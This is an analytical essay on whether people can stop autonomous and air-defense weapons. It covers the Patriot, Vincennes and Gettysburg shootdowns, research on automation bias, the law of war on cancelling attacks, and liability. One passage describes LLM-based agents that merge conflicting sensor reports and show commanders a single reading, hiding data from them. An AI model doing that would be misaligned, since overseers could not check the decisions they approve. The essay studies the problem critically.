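How much proof a weapon needs that an order is genuine should depend on the harm a mistake would do. The Cipher Brief puts the price of the cheapest attack drones at about $400, so losing one to a false abort matters much less than hitting a bus. But an enemy who could forge an abort every time would have a complete defense against them. For an interceptor protecting a city, a single false abort could be deadly. An order to attack a new target needs stricter proof than an order to stop, since a forged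 one could turn the weapon on its own side. These risks justify verifying an abort order but not ignoring one that has been verified.

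## How well do people use the power to stop a weapon?

Air defense crews have had the power to abort attacks for decades, and official inquiries describe several occasions when they used it badly or not at all. They failed for four reasons, often more than one at a time. They had too little time, lacked a crucial piece of information, trusted a machine or a colleague that was wrong, or suspected a mistake and did not say "stop". Fixing one of these problems may not fix the others. For example, an extra minute does little to help a crew whose screens still show a friendly aircraft as a missile.

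The record is good evidence of how people fail to stop weapons, but not of how often they fail, because nobody holds an inquiry when a crew calls off a bad shot in time.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

On the night of March 22, 2003, a US Patriot battery guarding a base in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning there from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. Patriot's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radars, and the battery's crew relied on that classification when they decided to fire in self-defense.

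Shukla's *Anatomy of a Fratricide* reports that the US investigators concluded the Tornado's identification system was probably not working. The British inquiry also criticized the rules of engagement, the criteria for classifying something as a missile, and the crew's unrealistic training. A Patriot platoon leader quoted by Shukla said of that training, "all it trains you to do is just react". The battery also lacked communications equipment, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.

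Accounts differ on how long the crew had. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, puts it at less than ten seconds from detection to impact, citing John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the Army. The British defence ministry's summary of its own inquiry says the crew had about a minute to decide, and that the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado if they had waited, because the aircraft's flight path was changing. The official figure deserves more weight. Ten seconds would have given the crew almost no chance, but if they had a minute, the bigger problem was that they had learned to trust the software and shoot quickly.

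The Army then told its batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that Patriot could not fire until a person took a deliberate extra step. On April 2, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Something that looked like a missile had appeared on the screens, and the tactical director ordered the launchers to "ready" in preparation. The system was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. According to Hawley, as quoted by Americans for Responsible Innovation, the director either did not know this would happen or forgot it under pressure.

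The director thought there was still a decision to make. The safeguard the Army had added after the first accident worked only if everyone understood what the next step would trigger.

In 2005, a Defense Science Board task force, a panel of Pentagon advisers, reviewed Patriot's performance. It blamed Patriot's problems on unreliable identification, poor sharing of the air picture, and largely automatic operation by crews the Army had trained to trust the software. Operating that way suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq most of what flew past the batteries was friendly. The panel recommended giving operators more control.

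### USS Vincennes, 1988

More human control would not have prevented the worst of these disasters. On July 3, 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when it shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's automated air defense system.

The Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had correctly recorded the airliner as climbing and transmitting a civilian code. But people in the ship's combat information center, where the crew watches its screens and makes firing decisions, reported a descending Iranian F-14 fighter. The investigators attributed this to "scenario fulfillment", meaning that the crew expected an attack and unconsciously distorted the data to fit that expectation.

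The captain of the USS Vincennes had about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire. One officer said the plane might be a commercial flight. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, had already judged it harmless, but assumed that the crew of the more advanced Vincennes knew something he didn't. He later wrote that he had not thought to push them to identify the aircraft again.

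This case is a problem for the view that human control is the safe default. The correct information was on the ship, there was time to look at it, and at least two people had doubts.

### USS Gettysburg, 2024

The Gettysburg, another Aegis cruiser, ran air defense for the Harry S. Truman's carrier group in the Red Sea. Early on December 22, 2024, local time, it fired a missile at each of two F/A-18 Super Hornets returning to the carrier. The first jet's crew ejected and survived, and the second missile missed.

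The Navy released a heavily redacted investigation a year later. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman's Eventful Deployment* (2025) lists what impaired the crew's view of the sky. A new shift was taking over, a helicopter landing had reduced the ship's radar coverage, and the radar on the group's early-warning plane had a fault. The ship's system for identifying friendly aircraft had also malfunctioned. Shukla reports that it had failed an average of eleven times a day in the week before. It failed five more times in the last five hours, and nobody reported this up the chain of command.

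So the two jets appeared as unknown contacts, and the crew took them for cruise missiles like those Yemen's Houthi forces had been firing at the group for hours. But The Washington Times (2025) mentions "multiple data points" that should have identified the aircraft as friendly. The first jet had already checked in with the carrier's approach controllers, and some people in the group knew who was in it while the cruiser was shooting at it.

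The crew also believed that their equipment was working. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) reports that investigators faulted people throughout the chain of command for relying too much on the ship's technology and for not voicing concerns. The investigators put most of the blame on the captain, whose decision to fire they called "neither reasonable nor prudent".

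#### Did anyone try to stop the missiles?

People did call for the ship to stop, but nobody with the authority to order it did so in time. In Shukla's chronology, the first launch came about a minute after detection, and the second about 40 seconds later. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the strike group's lawyer next noticed friendly markers on what the crew had labeled a cruise missile, and that someone then called over a voice circuit, "Stop shooting at us." The article also reports that for almost five minutes, the battle watch captain, the officer monitoring the engagements, gave no order to break engagement, hold fire or cease fire. Calls to cease fire went ignored or unheard, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

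It is less clear why the second missile missed. The Washington Times reports that it "deactivated before impact" but doesn't say that anyone deactivated it. The missile was an SM-2, which normally needs the ship's radar to light up the target near the end of its flight, so a quick crew could in principle make it miss. But the miss can be explained without any action by the ship's crew. According to the aircrew, the pilot lit the afterburners, the missile's motor burned out, and the missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the jet before exploding in the water. The published findings do not establish that anyone sent either missile a command to abort.

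An order to stop would probably have come too late for the first jet. For the second, someone would have had to recognize the mistake and reach the cruiser within about 40 seconds. The Gettysburg also targeted a third Super Hornet but never fired on it, and five minutes without an order to stop could have led to the loss of that aircraft too.

The group worked under what the Navy calls "command by negation", in which a subordinate commander acts on the overall plan unless a superior objects. Shukla argues that this suits situations where everyone's equipment works and everyone has the same view of the situation. When the equipment fails, a confused superior says nothing, and silence counts as permission. An operator-supervised weapon works the same way, with software in place of the subordinate.

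U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) blames a lack of "forceful backup" aboard the cruiser Gettysburg. The Navy uses the phrase to mean speaking up firmly when a superior is about to make a mistake. The release also blames a lack of shared training, which would have made it easier to tell a captain he is wrong and to believe a colleague's warning. The Gettysburg had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the strike group, and an oiler shortage had cut a planned ten-day exercise to two days.

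The captain did have reason to fear waiting. Real cruise missiles had come in that night, and one that got through could have killed many of his sailors.

Crews can also stop a missile by mistake. In June 2017, according to The War Zone's *Report Says Missile Defense Test Failed Because Sailor Pushed The Wrong Button*, a sailor on USS John Paul Jones pressed the wrong button during a missile defense test, which made an experimental interceptor destroy itself on its way to the target but put nobody in danger.

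### Experiments on trusting the machine

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it properly. The best average figure comes from *Automation Bias* by Kate Goddard and colleagues (2012), which pooled studies of software that advises on medical decisions. Wrong advice raised the risk of a wrong decision by 26 percent compared with no advice.

Mary Cummings, a former Navy fighter pilot, ran the experiments closest to stopping a weapon in flight. She and Stephanie Guerlain (2007) had 42 Navy personnel each supervise 8, 12 or 16 simulated Tomahawk missiles and redirect them to urgent new targets while handling other tasks. Participants with 16 missiles did significantly worse on three measures of performance and lost track of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain suggested that performance declines once an operator is busy more than about 70 percent of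 the time. This is evidence of overload more than of bias. Cummings had addressed bias in 2004, when she warned against high levels of automation in military command because decision aids are never perfectly reliable and people under time pressure tend to follow them anyway.

Later field exercises gave more optimistic results. In *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Julie Adams and colleagues studied exercises for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one person directed more than a hundred drones and ground robots. They estimated that the person was overloaded only about 3 percent of the time. One person could cope because the swarm handled most of the details itself. But a manageable workload doesn't show that the person would have caught one drone attacking the wrong vehicle.

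In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations about Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues briefly showed images to more than 500 people and asked them to judge whether each showed enemies or civilians. Participants then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. When the robot disagreed, they usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50. The participants were not soldiers and no lives were at stake, so the exact figures may not carry over to a military crew.

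Training and experience may matter a lot. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. Some then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect leveled off among the most knowledgeable. The survey sampled the general public, and nobody has shown that soldiers show the same pattern. If they do, a short introductory course could make them worse supervisors than no course at all.

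Newer systems may make checking harder. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) considers agents built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which could combine battlefield data for a commander. Such an agent would choose which sensors to use, decide which conflicting reports to rely on and set its own intermediate goals. Suppose a radar measures a truck's speed at 45 miles an hour and a camera measures 38. The agent may treat both readings as the same truck and show the commander only one. If there were really two trucks, the person approving the strike might never learn that the readings had differed.

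Davidovic concludes that human judgment becomes ineffective in those parts of the process and that militaries can't justify using such agents there for now. Her argument has no experimental support, and she acknowledges that it is unclear how far armed forces have gone in this direction. The argument would also be somewhat weaker if the agent displayed the conflicts it had resolved and the data it had discarded, although reading them would take time that the agent was supposed to save the commander.

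### Twenty seconds in Gaza

The best-known claim about rushed approval concerns people who check targets before a strike. In April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call on Lavender, an Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. Six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers told him that Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 people early in the war, that the army knew it was wrong about 10 percent of the time, and that the main check was whether the target was a man. One officer, who called himself a "stamp of approval", said he spent about 20 seconds on each target.

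The Israeli military denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It said its information systems are tools for analysts, who must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the requirements of international law and military directives.

These accounts conflict on what Lavender did, but less on whether the checks took 20 seconds, because an army can require independent checks and still have officers who rush them. Testimony from unnamed officers is weaker evidence than a published inquiry, but there were six of them, and the military did not say in its reply how long the checks took.

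Going by the officers' numbers, someone would have reason to hurry. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each, which is about three years of full-time work for one person. If the 10 percent error rate was right, about 3,700 of those names were mistakes, and checking that a target is male would catch very few of them.

More time helps only if the officer has other information to check. An officer who has only outdated intelligence is no more likely to notice the error in ten minutes than in 20 seconds. Press reports partly blame outdated intelligence for the 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran.

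### A five-second minimum

In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed that the US Congress require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack. Commanders could waive the rule when a mission required it, as long as Congress was notified. Defensive systems that must act without delay would be exempt.

The group bases the number on research into how quickly people understand a new situation. It argues that people can't form even a minimal picture in less than about three seconds, and that the gains shrink after about seven. One of its two main sources is a laboratory study by Zhenji Lu and colleagues (2017), in which 34 drivers watched traffic clips of 1 to 20 seconds and then reconstructed where the cars had been. Their placement of the cars stopped improving at 7 to 12 seconds, but their estimates of the cars' speed were still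 improving at 20. An air defense crew needs to judge speed and direction to tell a landing jet from a missile. It also has to decide whether to overrule a computer, which Lu's participants did not have to do.

The group's own account of Patriot further weakens the case for five seconds. In it, the group argues that when a crew has ten seconds or less, the distinction between manual and automatic operation becomes meaningless, because nobody can understand and override a recommendation that fast. If that is right, five seconds is at most half of what a crew would need. The group replies that five seconds is a minimum, which preserves "some possibility of intervention" but does not guarantee that a crew can intervene.

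The minimum would also have made little difference in the cases that motivate it.

| Case | Time to decide | Would a five-second rule have added time? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About a minute (British inquiry), or under 10 seconds to impact (Hawley, as cited by the group) | Not on the British figure |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | None after the launchers became ready | Yes |
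| USS Vincennes, 1988 | 3 minutes 40 seconds | No |
| USS Gettysburg, 2024 | About a minute before the first launch | No |
| Target approvals in Gaza, as one officer described them | About 20 seconds | No |

The second Patriot case is the best argument for the proposal. A five-second pause between "ready" and launch might have let the crew see that the system was about to fire. But Patriot is a strong candidate for the exemption, so the rule might not have applied.

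The exemption is hard to avoid, because Ukrainian air defense crews who have six seconds to react to a fast drone can't give up five of them. But a loitering munition flying at 50 meters a second travels only 250 meters in five seconds, and if it can circle, the delay makes almost no difference. The rule would therefore apply mostly to weapons whose operators could wait much longer. The group's own evidence would better support a delay of 20 or 30 seconds for those weapons.

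The proposal's main effect may be to make the military justify using weapons that operators can't stop. A drone with no link gives its operator no time to intervene after launch, so commanders would need a waiver or an exemption to use it, and Congress would be told about the waivers. That would be a real change even if nobody ever used the five seconds to stop an attack.

### What training and design can change

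Remedies for misplaced trust are the best tested. Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000), in *Automation Bias and Errors*, warned some participants in a flight simulation about automation bias and the mistakes it causes. The training made people less likely to follow a wrong instruction from the computer, but no less likely to miss a problem that the computer had failed to flag. Working in pairs made no difference to either kind of mistake, which suggests that a second person at the console may not catch the first one's errors.

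In another experiment, Skitka and colleagues found that people made fewer of these errors when they knew they would have to answer for their accuracy or overall performance. Jennifer Elin Bahner and colleagues (2008) exposed some participants to computer failures during training. These participants later checked the computer's advice more thoroughly, though the training did not fully prevent them from following bad advice. The experiment had only 24 participants, and all these studies used simulators. Bahner's results support showing crews their systems' mistakes during training. The Tornado inquiry found that Patriot training did the opposite.

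Training also seems to make people more willing to say "stop", if they rehearse it. Kimberly Smith-Jentsch and colleagues (1996), in *Training Team Performance-Related Assertiveness*, found that teaching people why they should speak up changed their attitudes, but that they needed practice and feedback to do it during a task. The close air support rule allows anyone to call an abort, but the Gettysburg incident suggests that people also need a channel on which somebody is listening.

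Missing information is mostly an engineering problem. A Navy officer told The War Zone that the flaw in how Aegis handled friend-or-foe identification affected ships across the fleet. Since the shootdown, the Navy has spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis deficiencies and started 15 training initiatives, but it has published no results showing that crews now make fewer mistakes. One inexpensive improvement would be to make failures obvious to the crew. The Gettysburg's watch did not know that its identification system was down, so it had no reason to look for friendly aircraft some other way.

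Training helps least when operators have too little time. People get faster with practice, but nobody has trained a crew to reconsider a target in two seconds. Designers and commanders can give each operator fewer weapons, choose weapons that can circle, or move the decision earlier in the attack. Cummings and Guerlain's results support giving each operator fewer weapons, at least for missiles like the ones they simulated, because their operators coped with 12 but struggled with 16.

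The organization that runs a weapon also affects how well people supervise it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a November 2024 paper by Lauren Kahn and colleagues, contrasts the Army's heavy reliance on automation in Patriot with the Navy's closer human control of Aegis. The Gettysburg shot down the Super Hornet the following month. Closer control depends on a crew that has trained together recently and knows which of its instruments are broken, and the Gettysburg's crew met neither condition that night.

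## What does the law of war require when an attack should be stopped?

The law of war's rules on stopping an attack exist to protect civilians, so they have little bearing on the Gettysburg, which fired at aircraft from its own side. They are much more relevant to the Vincennes, or to a minibus pulling up beside a truck. The main rule is Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that sets out most modern rules on the conduct of attacks. An attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection. Hospitals have such protection, as do nuclear power plants under a separate rule. The attack must also stop if it becomes apparent that the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

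An attack must stop if the harm to civilians near the target would be excessive, but their presence alone doesn't require this. It must also stop if the target itself turns out to be civilian, however small the expected harm. An attack is suspended when the munition breaks off and circles, and cancelled when its operator steers it into an empty field.

Customary law, which comes from what states do and accept as binding, applies even to countries that never joined the treaty. Under Rule 19 of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) study of customary rules, each side must do everything feasible to cancel or suspend the attack. The treaty clause omits the word "feasible" and on its face requires the attack to stop. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) uses the softer customary wording and cites the treaty for it as well.

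The United States is not a party to the treaty, but its Law of War Manual also uses a standard of feasible precautions. According to Sari, under the manual, attackers must review whether their information about a target is accurate and reliable. They must also believe honestly and in good faith that the target is lawful, and "mere speculation" cannot support that belief. Those passages concern the decision to attack. US close air support procedure is more specific about stopping an attack because it lists cases in which a controller must abort.

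Nobody disputes that the law of war covers autonomous weapons, but how it applies to them is partly unclear or disputed, according to SIPRI (2023), a Stockholm peace research institute. The duty to cancel an attack is hard to interpret mainly because of the words "apparent" and "feasible", and because the treaty clause doesn't specify who must stop the attack.

### Apparent to whom?

If a drone's software labels an object on the road as a bus but no person sees the image, it is not obvious that the danger to civilians has become "apparent".

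For the ICRC, the reason to stop an attack would have to become apparent to a person, because people must judge whether an attack is lawful and machines can only carry out technical tasks along the way. Read narrowly, this would reward an army for not looking, since nobody can learn anything during the attack from a drone that sends back no video. But the ICRC also holds that commanders must use information from all sources reasonably available to them, and must keep collecting it up to the launch and, where feasible, during the attack. If the camera has picked up the bus and a working link could have shown it to the operator, an army can hardly plead that nobody was watching the screen.

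The weapons lawyer Bill Boothby, in *AI Warfare and the Law*, reads the article differently. As Sari reports his argument, Article 57(2) is "agnostic" about whether a person or a machine takes the precautions, because its wording is passive. If a weapon chooses its own target and no person could ensure compliance beforehand, the weapon has to make the determinations itself. On this reading, a bus that the software has recognized would be apparent enough that the weapon would have to break off the attack. *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* similarly argues that a weapon able to take every required precaution would not violate the law even without meaningful human control.

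Boothby's reading requires more of the weapon, and it protects the people on the bus only if the weapon can do what it requires. The Molniya's software can't tell a truck from a bus, so it would not detect the bus. A weapon that did would then face the harder task of deciding whether killing the passengers would be excessive, and Sari reports near universal agreement that present AI systems can't make that kind of judgment. Boothby wrote in an earlier book that autonomous attack decisions were unlikely to satisfy the targeting rules for the foreseeable future, except in unusual places with no civilians.

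Sari agrees with Boothby about the text and argues against the ICRC that if only people may make the legal determination, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which the ICRC does not believe. This is because the duty to verify a target concerns the particular object the weapon will hit, and an autonomous weapon picks that object only after activation. The ICRC's solution is for commanders to assess every possible strike in advance, and to limit the weapon's targets, area and running time tightly enough to make that realistic.

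Relying on advance planning works better for choosing targets than for stopping attacks. The duty to cancel exists largely for events that planners did not foresee, so planning cannot fully discharge it. The ICRC seems to accept this, because it cites the same duty as evidence that instructions issued in advance are not enough by themselves. It therefore also calls for a person who watches the attack and can step in. The ICRC has the stronger argument on the duty to cancel, at least where civilians may appear, until software can judge whether harm to them would be excessive.

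It is also unclear how sure someone must be of a mistake before they have to stop an attack. Before an attack, Additional Protocol I presumes in case of doubt that a normally civilian object is civilian. Countries differ on how much doubt they tolerate. Britain's manual applies the presumption only if the doubt is "substantial", Norway's allows an attack when the target is more likely than not lawful, and France and Spain ask for reasonable certainty. "Apparent" seems to require more than doubt, so an operator who suspected a mistake could let the attack run. That would be odd, because the same suspicion might have prevented the launch a minute earlier.

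Sari argues that the certainty needed to verify a target should depend on the military advantage and on the danger of a mistake. The same approach makes sense for deciding when to stop an attack. If a drone can circle for another minute with no disadvantage, suspicion of a mistake should be enough to stop the attack.

### Who has to stop the attack?

Article 57(2)(b) does not say who must stop an attack, whereas the clause before it, Article 57(2)(a), applies to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". At the conference that drafted the treaty, Switzerland and Austria argued that the duties in Article 57(2) could realistically concern only senior commanders. Sari finds that state practice has since rejected that limit. Under Britain's manual, anyone from a commander-in-chief down to a single soldier who opens fire on their own initiative is responsible, as long as they have some discretion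 in how to carry out the attack.

The drafting history also supports the wider reading. The ICRC's 1973 commentary on the draft says that it treated the people who launch an attack separately from those who plan it because earlier observations may have been partly wrong and circumstances may have changed. Both are good reasons for a duty to cancel, and the operator is often the person best placed to notice either problem.

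The legal scholar Lena Trabucco summarizes her three articles on human control in Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons*. In her account, operators guide a weapon, observe it and stop engagements that risk breaking the law. An operator with a working abort control has real discretion over the attack, so the duty to stop it should bind that operator as well as the commander. Even without that control, an operator can still take feasible steps, such as calling whoever has it.

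People remain responsible for a precaution even when a machine carries it out. Sari is clear on this point, despite being willing to delegate a good deal to machines.

Lawyers also disagree about when an attack by an autonomous weapon begins. The ICRC says it begins when the weapon is activated. A drone that spends 20 minutes searching for trucks would then be attacking the whole time, and somebody would have to be ready to cancel the attack. Diego Mauri, whom Sari cites, holds that a weapon attacks only when it uses force against a selected target, so recalling a drone that was still searching would not count as cancelling an attack. The operator would still have a reason to recall it if civilians filled the area, because a broader duty to take constant care to spare civilians covers the whole military operation.

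### What is feasible when nobody can recall the weapon?

Feasible means practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, taking humanitarian and military considerations into account. Military considerations can include the risk to an army's own troops, other demands on its surveillance aircraft and which weapons it has available. The duty requires effort rather than a guaranteed result. When drafting the related duty to verify targets, the conference rejected wording that would have required attackers to "ensure" that targets were military, because delegates thought an absolute duty unrealistic.

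Customary law bans weapons that attackers cannot direct at a specific military target, or whose effects they cannot limit as the law requires. An artillery shell can pass that test, and neither it nor a Storm Shadow missile is illegal just because nobody can recall it.

Attackers must take feasible precautions in choosing their weapons, and the ICRC argues that they can't excuse omitting a precaution by saying the weapon they chose didn't allow it. If another available weapon would let a person intervene before the strike and so reduce harm to civilians, the law may require using it. Boothby accepts a version of this, writing that the attacker should send a crewed mission if it can meet the duty to verify a target and an autonomous one can't.

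Both camps accept that the law can prohibit using a weapon in a particular attack. They disagree more about whether states must build an abort function into their autonomous weapons.

The argument for requiring an abort mechanism in autonomous weapons is that the duty to cancel attacks would mean little if an army could escape it by buying weapons that nobody can stop. The ICRC therefore holds that designers must let users monitor an autonomous weapon, intervene and deactivate it in time. In its view, a weapon that does not allow this must be able to destroy or neutralize itself, with a backup that deactivates it once it no longer serves its military purpose. A 1907 convention on naval contact mines set a precedent by requiring certain mines to become harmless when their users lose control of them.

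Sari also cites Kimberley Trapp, who reads the treaty as giving states a standing duty to develop the means of gathering information, in line with their resources. If states must build the sensors that reveal a bus, one can readily argue that they must also build a way to act on what those sensors detect.

Article 57 can also be read as not requiring weapons that can be recalled. On this reading, it regulates attacks rather than weapon design, and it applies to shells and bombs that nobody could recall in 1977. States have written explicit rules when they wanted weapons to switch themselves off. The 1907 convention did this, and the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions exempts some small munitions from its ban only if they have self-destruct and self-deactivation features, among other conditions. Those provisions would have been less necessary if general law already required such features.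 The ICRC is also asking for a new treaty that would require timely intervention and deactivation, and it acknowledges that states disagree about which design requirements follow from existing law.

Present law probably imposes no general duty to build an abort function into a weapon. But an army that buys only weapons without one won't be able to use them lawfully in many places, especially if the flight is long and civilians are moving about nearby. Parties to Additional Protocol I must also review new weapons to see whether the law would forbid their use in some or all circumstances, a step that *Autonomy and Precautions* treats as essential. For a weapon without an abort function, a serious review should at least produce restrictions, such as a ban on daytime attacks on open roads.

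Jamming complicates this, because it can disable a weapon's abort function during an attack. Blank (2025), in *The Law of Armed Conflict*, concludes that losing the technology that forces rely on to judge proportionality and take precautions does not reduce their core obligations. An operator whose link fails without warning can't be expected to abort the attack. But a commander who knows that the enemy jams every attack has to plan as if the drone had no abort function.

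### A bus ten seconds before impact

A loitering munition is diving at a military truck. Ten seconds before impact, a bus with 30 passengers stops beside it.

The operator first has to judge whether the expected harm is now excessive. If the truck is carrying tents, the harm is almost certainly excessive, and the attack has to stop. If the truck is about to fire rockets at a crowded village, destroying it could save more people than the bus holds, so the harm might not be excessive. Even then, the law requires feasible steps to reduce civilian harm, so the operator should keep the weapon circling if the bus is about to move on and the rockets are not yet ready.

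The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) describes a bus that had carried soldiers but returned to purely civilian use before the strike. If that bus is the target, the operator does not need to weigh civilian harm against military advantage. The bus is no longer a military objective, so the attack must end once this is apparent.

Suppose the first munition has a working abort function and the harm would be excessive. With the timings from the earlier example, stopping the attack takes exactly ten seconds, which is just fast enough to save the bus. An operator who tries but takes a second longer will not save it, but has probably met the duty, because the law requires feasible efforts, whether or not they succeed. An operator who understands the danger in time and decides to continue the attack has violated the duty.

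Sometimes people other than the operator are responsible for a failure to stop an attack. If local procedure requires a commander's permission to abort and getting it takes 20 seconds, even the quickest operator could not save a passing bus. The army could have avoided this by letting operators abort without permission, which has little downside when the target is a parked truck. A commander who gives one person too many munitions to watch is responsible in much the same way.

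Without an abort function, nobody can break the duty to cancel in those ten seconds, because cancelling isn't feasible. The legal argument is then about the decision to launch. If the road was a bus route and the munition had a 20-minute flight, the commander should have expected a bus. If a munition with a wave-off function was on the next launcher and the link was clear, it is hard to see why the commander didn't use it. But if the army had closed the road, had watched it for hours and had no better weapon, the attack may have been lawful even though 30 people died.

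The passengers die in every version. An army without abort functions also has fewer moments at which it can be found to have broken the law, because its operators never get a second chance to decide. Courts have a good reason to accept the ICRC's argument about the choice of weapon, because it largely removes that advantage.

### When is failing to stop an attack a crime?

Breaking a rule on precautions violates the law of war but isn't automatically a war crime. Crootof (2016), in *War Torts*, explains that under international law and most national systems, people commit war crimes only if they act "willfully", meaning with intent or recklessness. The Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court, generally requires intent and knowledge. Under the statute, it is a crime to intentionally launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm.

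This requirement exists because criminal punishment marks a person as blameworthy. An operator who honestly mistakes a bus for an armored vehicle has not chosen to kill civilians. Domestic military law can still punish carelessness that falls short of a war crime.

The hard case is the operator who sees the bus, understands what it is and deliberately does not press the abort button. The Rome Statute defines the relevant crimes in terms of launching or directing an attack, and Sari notes that the International Criminal Court has defined directing an attack as selecting the target and deciding on the attack. The operator might have done both lawfully before the bus arrived. A defense lawyer would argue that failing to cancel the attack is a separate wrong, which the statute does not list.

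A prosecutor could reply by comparing the case with a laser-guided bomb. Someone who keeps the laser on a target after recognizing that it is a bus is actively guiding the bomb. The operator of an autonomous weapon makes the same choice by doing nothing, and it would be strange if automation turned a crime into an omission that nobody could prosecute. This argument is more convincing where the operator had a clear duty, a working control and enough time, but a court would still have to accept it. An operator who froze or trusted the software too much is very unlikely to be a war criminal on either view.

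Jonathan Kwik argues that the unpredictability of modern AI gives users more room to stay ignorant of the danger their weapons pose to civilians, even after an incident has killed some. In his model, a user who learns of such an incident can choose whether to investigate, and the law's knowledge requirement creates a perverse incentive not to. For example, an army that never studies why its drones hit buses can more easily claim that it did not know they would. Treating deliberate ignorance as recklessness would help, but only in courts that accept recklessness in place of knowledge.

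### The commander, the state and the maker

In international criminal law, "command responsibility" is a narrow doctrine that holds commanders liable for crimes their subordinates commit. Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) lists its elements: there must be a crime, and the commander must have had effective control, known or had reason to know about the crime, and failed to prevent or punish it. People often say more broadly that the commander is responsible for whatever a weapon does. HCSS's *The International Law Implications of Emerging Terminology for AI* (2025), a note from a Hague think tank, warns that discussions of military AI use "command responsibility" in ways that depart from its meaning in international criminal law.

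Command responsibility fits a commander who knows that operators keep ignoring buses and does nothing, but it fits poorly when a drone malfunctions. A drone can't commit a crime, and if its operator didn't commit one either, the commander had no crime to prevent or punish.

The commander's own decisions are a better basis for a charge than a subordinate's crime. A commander who sends a weapon without an abort function into a market street, knowing that it will kill dozens of shoppers to hit one truck, has launched an unlawful attack and is guilty even if no subordinate committed a crime. Trabucco points out that commanders rarely know fully how a system will perform. She expects them to understand the risks of a particular weapon well enough to decide where to use it, but not to write code.

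A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, whether or not any individual committed a crime. This weakens the claim by GIGA, a German research institute, that spreading responsibility across commanders, operators, programmers and manufacturers creates an "accountability void", because the state is still responsible even though there may well be nobody to imprison. Crootof accepts that autonomous weapons will inevitably cause serious violations that nobody intended, and she thinks nobody should face criminal liability for them. She instead proposes a law of "war torts" that would make the state liable for the injury, much as a company is for an industrial accident. Her proposal would matter most to victims, who may otherwise have a valid legal claim but no court to bring it to.

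Makers of autonomous weapons are hard to hold legally responsible. Human Rights Watch lists the immunity of military manufacturers and loopholes in product liability law among the obstacles to suing them. Marta Bo argues that a programmer's criminal responsibility depends on whether they had control over the technology. A programmer who deliberately made a drone ignore abort orders in its final dive had a great deal of control over that feature. But a prosecutor would still have to prove a guilty state of mind about attacks months later, and the programmer could say that the army had asked for the feature, tested it and approved it.

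### Do operators take the blame for machines they can't control?

Some critics fear that operators will end up as a "moral crumple zone", a human part of the system that absorbs the blame when the machine fails. Trabucco's work gives this some support, noting that public debate treats operators as the ultimate safeguard although in some ways they have the least control of anyone involved. Designers have already decided what the screen shows, and commanders where the weapon goes. If the interface hides uncertainty or limits the override function, the operator's power to intervene becomes "more symbolic than substantive".

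Such an operator faces fairly little legal risk. Someone who could not have stopped the weapon did not fail to do what was feasible, and someone who did not understand what was happening is unlikely to have acted willfully. Internal inquiries, discipline and the press are a greater risk, because they don't have to apply those tests.

The inquiries into air defense accidents differed on where the blame lay. The 2005 review of Patriot mainly blamed the system and the way the Army ran it, while the investigation of the Gettysburg mainly blamed the captain. That finding is not obviously unfair, because he had more authority than a drone operator would have.

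To judge an operator fairly, investigators need to know how many seconds the operator had to act, what was on the screen and whether the abort control worked. A drone that leaves no video or operator log provides none of this evidence, and an operator who tried to stop the attack may be unable to prove it.

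## Do governments require that autonomous weapons can be stopped?

Existing law probably doesn't require armies to build an abort function into their weapons, so a firm requirement would have to come from a government's own rules or a new treaty. The published policies of the main military powers contain no firm requirement. US policy deals mostly with when a weapon must stop itself, and much less with when a person must be able to stop it. At the UN, states spent three years drafting measures that included deactivation, and in November 2026 they postponed deciding whether any of the text would be binding.

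### When a US weapon must stop itself

The Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to break off an attack or request operator input if the attack exceeds its limits. Those limits cover time, area and any other constraints that match the intentions of the commander and the operator.

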